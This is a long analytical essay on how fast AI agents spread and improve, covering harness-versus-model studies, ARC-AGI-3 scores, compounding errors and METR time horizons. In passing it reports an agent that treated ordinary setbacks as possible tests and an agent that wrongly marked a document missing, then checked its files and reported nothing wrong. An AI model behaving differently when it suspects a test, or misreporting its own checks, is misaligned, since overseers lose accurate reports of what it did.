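Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the other view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future, and to prescribe treating it as a tool that people can and should control. They present the prediction as a median outcome and give no probabilities.

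Their main point is that better AI has to pass through several stages before it changes how people live and work, and each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides, illustrates the stages with programming. The laundry can serve as a second, invented example:

| Stage | In programming | In the laundry's disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | Language models | Language models |
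| Innovation, which turns it into a product | A code editor with AI built in | An agent that settles invoice disputes |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps | One clerk tries the agent on easy cases |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | The laundry and its hotels share one delivery record, and most disputes disappear |

The last row shows the largest gain, but a better model does little to produce it. The gain requires the hotels to agree to the new record, somebody to pay for it, and the laundry's clerks to learn different work.

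Products also come more slowly than inventions because an agent that can do a task (capability) may not do it consistently (reliability). Suppose two agents each settle 80 of 100 disputes correctly. One fails on the same 20 every time, all involving foreign currency, so the laundry can send those to a clerk and trust the rest. The other fails on a different 20 each time, so the clerk has to check all 100. Ordinary accuracy tests give both agents the same score. In a February 2026 paper with Stephan Rabanser, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore proposed that developers measure reliability separately, because it has lagged behind capability (Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, 2026).

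In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their argument that AI's benefits and risks appear when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it. Interest in their earlier essay rose when GPT-5 disappointed many people, which they found strange because their thesis does not depend on how good any one model is.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since applied their view to particular kinds of work. *At a glance* lists their essays, including one from June 2026 arguing that AI has not replaced software engineers and will not. Another, from August, uses two case studies to argue that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, which fits what TasteVal leaves out. The subtitle of an earlier essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, denies that any level of capability will lead to sudden effects. If that is right, it matters little whether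 agents become useful before or after AGI, because AGI would not mark a turning point.

But AI may spread faster than earlier technologies, partly because a very able system might organise its own adoption. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of office jobs to actually doing half of them in less than three years, and a 50% chance that this will take less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage.

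Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on AI are, and should be, outside the systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. An agent could rewrite a bank's lending procedure overnight, but it could not give the bank permission to use the new procedure. This reply is strong where the law or a contract requires someone's consent, but much weaker for a software company that can change its methods in a week. Revenue is also an imperfect guide to how widely people use agents. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which only 6% of workers used agents daily.

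### What would tell the views apart

The views differ most clearly about two imaginary cases, one in which AI models stop improving and one in which a much better model appears overnight:

| View | If models stopped improving | If a much better model appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Limited parts are enough | Agents would keep spreading as firms divided up more of their work | It would help mainly with planning and unusual cases |
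| Intelligence must come first | Agents would remain tools that somebody has to operate | Usefulness would jump if the model had the missing abilities |
| Usefulness and ability rise together | Gains would soon level off | Agents would improve at many jobs at once, but unevenly |
| Organisations are the brake | Gains would keep growing for decades | Little would change for years in most firms |

Gwern also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what work people will do. Gwern expects competition to remove human approval from one process after another, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI. A firm's records could show how many of an agent's actions a person still approves and how that number changes when the firm adopts a better model, which would help show which prediction is coming true.

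If old procedures are what hold agents back, a new company built around agents should get far more out of the same model than an established rival. If the models lack abilities, as Patel argued in June 2025, the new company will run into the same gaps. Mollick's business was a very small example, with no staff to retrain or old systems to replace. He still thought it would need a few hours of human work a week. That is much less than a full-time job, but many times the 20 minutes a month he had asked for.

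## What carries an agent to a new task: the model, the software around it, or practice

When an agent succeeds at a new kind of work, the success could come from the model, the software around it, or the model's practice on similar tasks during training. If it comes mostly from the software, programmers can extend limited models to more kinds of work without waiting for better ones. If it comes mostly from the model, agents can be only as widely useful as models are intelligent. If it comes mostly from practice, agents will spread to one kind of work at a time, wherever a company can afford to build the training tasks.

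Researchers can separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it by changing one and keeping the other fixed. The effect of practice is harder to isolate because AI companies rarely disclose in detail what they train on.

### Changing one part at a time

Around 2023 many researchers tried to get more out of models by building elaborate software around them. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compared several of the resulting agents with some very simple methods on 164 short programming problems. One simple method asked GPT-4 for a program, ran it on the examples given with the problem and asked again if it failed, up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. This method was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. One of those agents, which searched through a tree of possible solutions, cost more than 50 times as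 much. Much of the benefit that researchers had credited to the design of their agents seems to have come from trying more than once.

Better models have since narrowed the differences between harnesses on larger software jobs. The benchmark SWE-bench tests whether an agent can repair real faults in open-source projects. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects published scores that range from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, depending on the harness, and from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together range only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that difference probably came from the newer model.

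The same survey includes mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives the model little more than a command line. It scored 76.8% with Opus 4.5, less than a point below the top of the range, but only 52.8% with the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By October 2026, the same harness was enough for the Chinese model Kimi K3 to solve 97.5% of 642 tasks on a harder benchmark, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 5, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, solved 99.4%. The gap was wider on the 51 hardest tasks, where Kimi K3 solved 88.2% and Claude Opus 5 solved 98.0%, though the two agents differ in both model and harness.

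METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) examines the complaint that METR's simple harnesses make agents look weaker than they are in commercial ones. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The paper compares Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a bare loop of acting and reading the result. It also compares GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR harness in which some sub-agents propose actions and others rate them.

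To check whether the differences could be due to chance, the researcher resampled the results at random many times. Claude Code beat the bare loop in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference was statistically significant. The commercial harnesses may have been at a disadvantage because people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more "if you want", although there was no user to answer.

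Other comparisons show much larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that the harness can matter more than the model, relying partly on a leaderboard run by Kapoor's group. On that leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness made for software work and 34% in a generalist one, while GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four harnesses on simulated customer service for a shop. A bare loop, similar to the one that had done well for METR, was the worst harness for all three models. GPT-4o scored up to 27 percentage points lower with it than with another harness, a difference of only four of the 15 tasks.

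These findings are compatible if an unsuitable harness hurts performance more than an elaborate one helps. An agent that cannot edit files properly will fail at programming no matter how capable its model is. But once the harness gives the model the information it needs and a way to act on it, additional features seem to add little.

### Every model in every harness

In a larger study, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, testing each model in both a common harness and its developer's own harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they estimated that the strongest and weakest models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best and worst harnesses differed by 0.087, so the model mattered about five times as much.

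That ratio depends on what the researchers chose to compare. Their models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 down to GPT-5-nano, a very small model, whereas all four harnesses came from capable teams. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, compared ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks such as updating business records and repairing software. A program scored each finished product out of 100. These are the results for four of the models:

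| Model | Score in its best harness | Score in its worst harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.1 (OpenClaw) | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 6.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 69.5 (OpenCode) | 60.0 (Claude Code) | 9.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.6 (Hermes) | 52.2 (Nanobot) | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.1 (OpenCode) | 25.9 (Goose) | 39.2 |

In each of the five leading harnesses, the best and worst of the ten models were 11 to 15 points apart. For every model except Qwen, the best and worst harnesses were 5 to 9.5 points apart. The model therefore mattered roughly twice as much as the harness here, whereas Shi and colleagues found a fivefold difference.

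Qwen, which the researchers ran on their own hardware, scored higher in OpenCode than Kimi K3 did in Claude Code, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to extend limited models. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher in its worst harness than Qwen did in its best, and models with higher average scores tended to depend less on the harness.

Part of each score comes from how well a particular model and harness suit each other. Yao and colleagues measure this as

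I = Q − Q_model − Q_harness + Q_all

Q is the pair's score, Q_model is the model's average across harnesses, Q_harness is the harness's average across models, and Q_all is the average of all pairs. Kimi K3 averaged 66.0, Claude Code averaged 65.9 and all pairs averaged 65.0, so one would expect Kimi K3 in Claude Code to score about 67. It scored 60.0, about 7 points lower. Such mismatches can change which model looks better. *Mingbird* (2026), which describes a harness for models small enough to run on a Windows computer, cites a study of 66 combinations in which the ranking of the models changed with the harness.

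In one of Yao and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to collect documents from several people, one of whom had sent a revised résumé along with a declaration that was still valid. In the Hermes harness, GPT-5.6 Luna downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent a needless reminder. It then checked its saved files and found nothing wrong. In the Goose harness, the same model kept both documents. The researchers ran each pairing of model and harness only once per task, so chance may explain any single case like this.

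### Games without instructions

Most of these tests use work that models have often seen in training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of machine intelligence, describes a set of games meant to be new to every player. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. In an invented example, a player might discover that one key moves a red square, that touching a blue bar changes the square's shape, and that the level ends when the shape matches a pattern in the corner. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player has to explore, form a theory of the rules, guess the goal and plan.

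The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. A system earns points for finishing a level in few moves compared with a good human player. If that player needed h moves and the system needed a, the score for the level is

S = (h/a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A system that takes twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the score is

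E = (S₁ + 2S₂ + 3S₃ + 4S₄ + 5S₅)/15

A system that matched the human on three levels, took twice as many moves on the fourth and never finished the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 1)/15, or about 47%. A score is therefore not the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for that model in September, and the blog thezvi reports two for its successor in November:

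| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The foundation has not called this AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not enough evidence to do so (TNW, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

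### Why the setup changes the score

The two setups differ in what the model retains during a game. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. ARC Prize says the adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the conversation when it grows too long. ARC Prize does not add tools such as a way to run code.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had in the official setup. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the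 model produced a sixth as much text.

The difference was even clearer for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none" and 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum effort. Forgetting also makes runs more expensive. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra's run cost $24,200 in the standard setup and $4,100 in the adapted one, or about $440 and $75 for each of the 55 games.

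The gap between the setups thus mostly measures the effect of memory within one game, and harness designers can claim only fairly modest credit for it. Keeping a model's earlier thoughts helps only if some of them were right, and GPT-5.6 Sol still missed most of the available points with its memory intact. On the standard setup, where every model has the same handicap, the best score rose from 0.5% to 79% in under eight months.

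A harness can also supply its designers' insight into a task. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation's other co-founder, François Chollet, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out harnesses made for the test. An early trial showed why, because one such harness helped only on games that resembled those its designers had studied. Built by researchers who had seen three of the games, it raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left it at 0% on yet another.

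A more general approach worked much better. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against every move so far, and use it to plan. This is close to LeCun's design for an agent with a world model, except that a language model writes the world model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.3% in the official setup and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. The researchers reran games that had gone badly and kept the better result, and they could have studied the public games while designing the harness. Even so, the result is the best evidence here that a harness can make a model perform far better than it does alone.

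By September the newer model needed much less of this help. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them. Zeng and colleagues had built their harness to make older models do much of this. ARC Prize had expected good general ideas to move from harnesses into models, as step-by-step reasoning did when researchers first got it by prompting and OpenAI later trained it into a model called o1. If this keeps happening, a good harness will let its users do things some months before the next model can do them without it, and some of the work a programmer does to extend a limited model will be unnecessary a year later.

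### How much comes from practice

Opus 5's jump to 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 came after the format of the games was public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar ones. The company has not explained the improvement. The Decoder compared the result with scores on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, although no one can tell from the scores what Anthropic trained on.

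The foundation found a more direct sign of familiarity in its older tests, in which coloured grids reach the model as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 referred to the right colour for each number, although the prompt had not explained which number stood for which colour. The foundation infers that the model's training included a lot of material from the test. It argues more broadly in its paper that models can automate work where they know the subject well and developers can check the answers exactly. If so, extending them to another field would depend mainly on someone paying for the data and the checks.

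Results from small models give this argument some support. Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest of Anthropic's current models, solved 87.2% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 with the minimal harness, but ARC Prize lists it at 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3. Developers have more training tasks for programming than for any other kind of work, while ARC Prize designed its games to have as little in common with earlier ones as possible. A firm can therefore do quite well with a modest model on familiar, well-practised work, but would be unwise to expect the same model to manage when the work changes.

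Results in robotics support the opposite conclusion, because general models can now control machines with little or no practice. The blog thezvi quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 can control physical robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for, including unscrewing a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it outperformed other leading models in the same harness and most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots. Thezvi also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on Ember-0, another robotics benchmark, where the previous best was 20%.

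A general language model can compete with narrow systems built to move a robot's arms, which would once have seemed the obvious choice. This suggests that some of what the model learned from text, images and software carries over to physical tasks. But a robot would need to score far higher than 41% to work unattended, and mistakes do no damage on a simulated robot like RoboDojo's.

### Keeping what the agent has learned

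People can finish most of the ARC-AGI-3 games in a few minutes, so even a perfect score shows only brief learning. Patel's argument about continual learning is about improvement that lasts for months. Suppose the laundry's agent discovers in March that one hotel counts a duvet cover and two pillowcases as one set, which explains why its totals never match the invoices. An experienced clerk would remember this the next time the hotel complained, and might wonder whether other hotels counted the same way.

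A long context window would hold the discovery until the session ended. GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how much that can help within one job. But OpenAI notes that models perform slightly worse as the window fills, and the laundry could not keep one session open from March to October at a reasonable cost.

A memory file would last until October, but the agent might not find the right entry if a different member of the hotel's staff made the next complaint and worded it differently. Leading models still have trouble with long tasks. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, Fable 5.2 did poorly, only partly because of problems with memory. It also paid 40% more for its stock and treated ordinary setbacks as possible tests. The same model scored 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the setup that preserved its reasoning.

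If the agent turned the discovery into a written skill, it could apply the skill automatically, but it might also do so for hotels that count pillowcases separately. On SkillsBench, only the skills that people had chosen and checked made agents more successful. Jiang and colleagues describe testing as one stage in a skill's life, along with noticing when circumstances change and retiring the skill. In the laundry, somebody would have to do this work whenever a hotel changed how it counts. The more of it people do, the less the agent can be said to learn by itself.

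Further training changes the model itself, so of these methods it is the closest to how a clerk learns. It normally needs many examples and a way to score them, but the laundry has only one discovery from one hotel. Training on a narrow set of new examples can also damage the model's existing abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. AI companies therefore train new versions on large collections of tasks and release them to all their customers at once. This has worked very well for skills that many customers need, such as programming. A lesson that matters only to one laundry is unlikely to be in the collection, so the next version will probably lack the lesson about the duvet covers too.

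## Whether errors add up over long tasks

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right sounds dependable, but a long job can take hundreds of steps. If the agent takes each step correctly with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the job, the probability of completing all n steps is

pⁿ

If p, the chance of getting each step right, is 99%, the agent completes a 100-step job about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 attempts. If p is 99.9%, it completes the 100-step job about 90% of the time and the 1,000-step job about 37% of the time.

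Yann LeCun used this argument in 2023 against language models, which write one token at a time. He argued that each token has a small chance of taking the answer somewhere it cannot recover from, so a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. Applied to an agent's steps, the same reasoning gives sceptics a reason to expect failure on long jobs even when every step is easy.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the formula assumes the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. The second assumption is false for agents like the one that repaired the hotel-booking program.

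Suppose an agent makes an error with probability e at each step, and notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm. The probability of completing the job is then

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With errors at 1% of steps, the results are:

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
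| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing 90% of errors therefore helps as much as making 90% fewer. The extra steps that repairs take have little effect. If each repair took five steps, the chance of succeeding at a 1,000-step task would fall from 37% to about 35%.

The agent has to notice an error while it can still undo it. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and the agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each one. If 20 of the steps are irreversible, such as sending an e-mail or paying a bill, and the agent repairs 99% of its errors on the other 980, it would complete the job about 74% of the time. The irreversible steps would cause roughly twice as many failures as the rest. A person who checked only those 20 steps, and caught every error in them, would raise the success rate to about 91%.

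The share of errors an agent can repair also depends on whether something in the task detects them. The proof checker Lean rejects every faulty proof, for example, but a market report has no equivalent check for wrong figures.

### Small gains per step

Sinha and colleagues turn the first formula around to find the longest job an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of 693 steps, and at 99.99%, on one of about 6,900. A short test would hardly distinguish these three agents, yet the last can do tasks a hundred times as long as the first. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing on short tests while agents are quickly becoming able to complete longer tasks.

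To test models in practice, the researchers designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the first two words were "river" (17) and "table" (−40), the total would be −23. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

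Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had the correct total less than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could also do each step.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect. Models made more errors when the record contained more, and increasing their size did not prevent this. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained to predict likely text tends to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

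Errors of this kind make long tasks harder than pⁿ implies, because one mistake makes another more likely. But the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer in their context was wrong. These models are trained to succeed at tasks rather than to produce likely text, and their context leaves out their earlier reasoning. Either could explain the result. For models that do not reason first, removing earlier turns from the context helped, while asking them to check their answers only partly fixed the problem. This somewhat supports giving a critic agent a fresh context.

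Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up to 2,176 words in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, could not get past six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error every 10,000 steps.

The test counts any mistake as a failure, so it measures how often models make mistakes but not whether they can correct them. A real agent would also use a program to do the addition. But Sinha and colleagues found the same tendency to repeat errors in more realistic tests, including household chores and online shopping.

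### How METR measures length

METR's time horizons come from whole tasks, so they include whatever repairs an agent makes along the way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

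P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

t = h × 4^(−1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and about a tenth if the curve is flatter, with a β of 0.6.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems would not be a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide the problems among themselves. METR's longer tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

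METR's record runs from seconds to most of a day. The figures for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 are from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and most of the others are from the revised estimates that METR calls Time Horizon 1.1:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes | – |
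| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (spring 2026) | At least 16 hours | – |

The figure for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes before the revision. METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months. With the revised tasks, the doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and to models adapting to their mistakes, as the formula with repair would lead one to expect.

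The recent estimates are rough because METR ran short of difficult tasks. The revised set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the set had few that could show the limit of its ability. Lee reports that David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added the early Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that the set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

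### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent would have a half-life, equal to its 50% time horizon T₅₀. Its chance of completing a task of length t would be

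S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀)

To find the 80% horizon, set S to 0.8 and take logarithms of both sides:

T₈₀ = T₅₀ × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.322 × T₅₀

An agent with a two-hour half-life would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 39 minutes and 90% of the time on tasks of 18 minutes. For 99% success, tasks would have to be shorter than two minutes, and for 99.9%, about ten seconds. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

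Ord's model can also be used to estimate how long each of Karpathy's nines would take. Each additional nine divides the horizon by about ten, and recovering the original length takes a little over three doublings. An agent would therefore need about two years to handle tasks of the same length with one more nine if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about 14 months if it doubles every 131 days.

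Ord thought the good fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord noted that this could also happen if METR's testers differed in ability.

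Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, fairly close to the 0.322 predicted by Ord's relation. Later models fitted less well. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was originally estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes under Ord's relation, but METR estimated 27. Readers of the essay *METR Time Horizons* noticed a similar gap for Opus 4.6, which rose well above the trend at 50% success but stayed close to it at 80%.

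Some of the gap may come from the way METR fits its curves. METR (2026) explains that it uses one curve with two parameters for every level of success, so the two horizons are not separate measurements. If an agent improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve gets flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though it has not become worse at any task.

Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He now thinks agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). If he is right, an agent that has got through the first hours of a job is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was at the start. Sinha and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in models that did not reason first.

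Zhao shows that METR's curves cannot establish that an agent's hazard falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the other half. Its average success would be 73% on one-hour tasks, 58% on two-hour tasks and 45% on four-hour tasks. With a single constant hazard, success would drop from 73% to 53% and then 28%. The agent's hazard is constant within every task, but it seems to fall because nearly all the longer tasks that the agent completes are easy ones.

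Running the same task twice can help separate the two explanations. In this example, an agent succeeds on both attempts at a one-hour task 58% of the time, the same as its success rate for a single attempt at a two-hour task, because either way it faces two hours of risk. If the hazard fell during a task, two successes would be less common than one success at double the length. Zhao finds that they were more common for the five leading models in METR's older data. This is evidence against a falling hazard, though it depends on several assumptions that the data cannot test, and in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The result in the older data might mean that the hazard rises during a task, or only that human time roughly indicates how hard a task is for an agent.

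METR's repeated attempts also show that failures are not spread randomly across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites an analysis in which all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

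Agents therefore seem to fail on many long tasks because the task contains something they cannot do, and chance slips seem to explain fewer of the failures. This gives the sceptics a better argument than pⁿ does, because an agent can often recover from a slip by trying again but will probably need a better model or better tools to do something it lacks the ability to do.

### Longer and messier work

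METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result. The human times are also for people new to the project. Someone who already knew it would often be much faster, so a given horizon covers less of an experienced employee's day than it seems to.

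In November 2026 METR released a successor to its old test set, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Progress on tasks that a program can check is still exponential, but models are weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such work too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, when models a year earlier were clearly below it.

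OpenAI has published figures from its own researchers' work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports these success rates for agents working without human intervention:

| Human time for the assignment | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The longer assignments take about twice as long, so if the risk of failure were constant over time, the success rate would be squared, giving 5% in March and 21% in October. Both actual figures are much higher. On freelance projects, success does not fall with length. OpenAI's researchers presumably choose what to hand over, so the long assignments may be ones that suit agents. The kind of work made at least as much difference as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 25% of those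 to write software for running finished models.

The figures at 80% success are much less impressive. Naam calculates that agents reach that rate only on assignments of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. This gap is a good reason not to use METR's horizons to forecast how an agent will perform in an office. Even at the companies that build the agents, people who want delegated work to usually come back right must still keep assignments short.

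### Succeeding every time

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's usual threshold of 50% success is far too low, because the main problem with these systems is reliability, which a graph of 50% success does not address at all. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could spoil the result. If one task in 50 were impossible because of a design mistake, even a perfect agent would score only 98%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it has not measured them directly.

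A more practical way to measure reliability is to repeat the same task. The benchmark τ-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer service, uses a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. For a task on which the agent succeeded in c of n attempts, the usual estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

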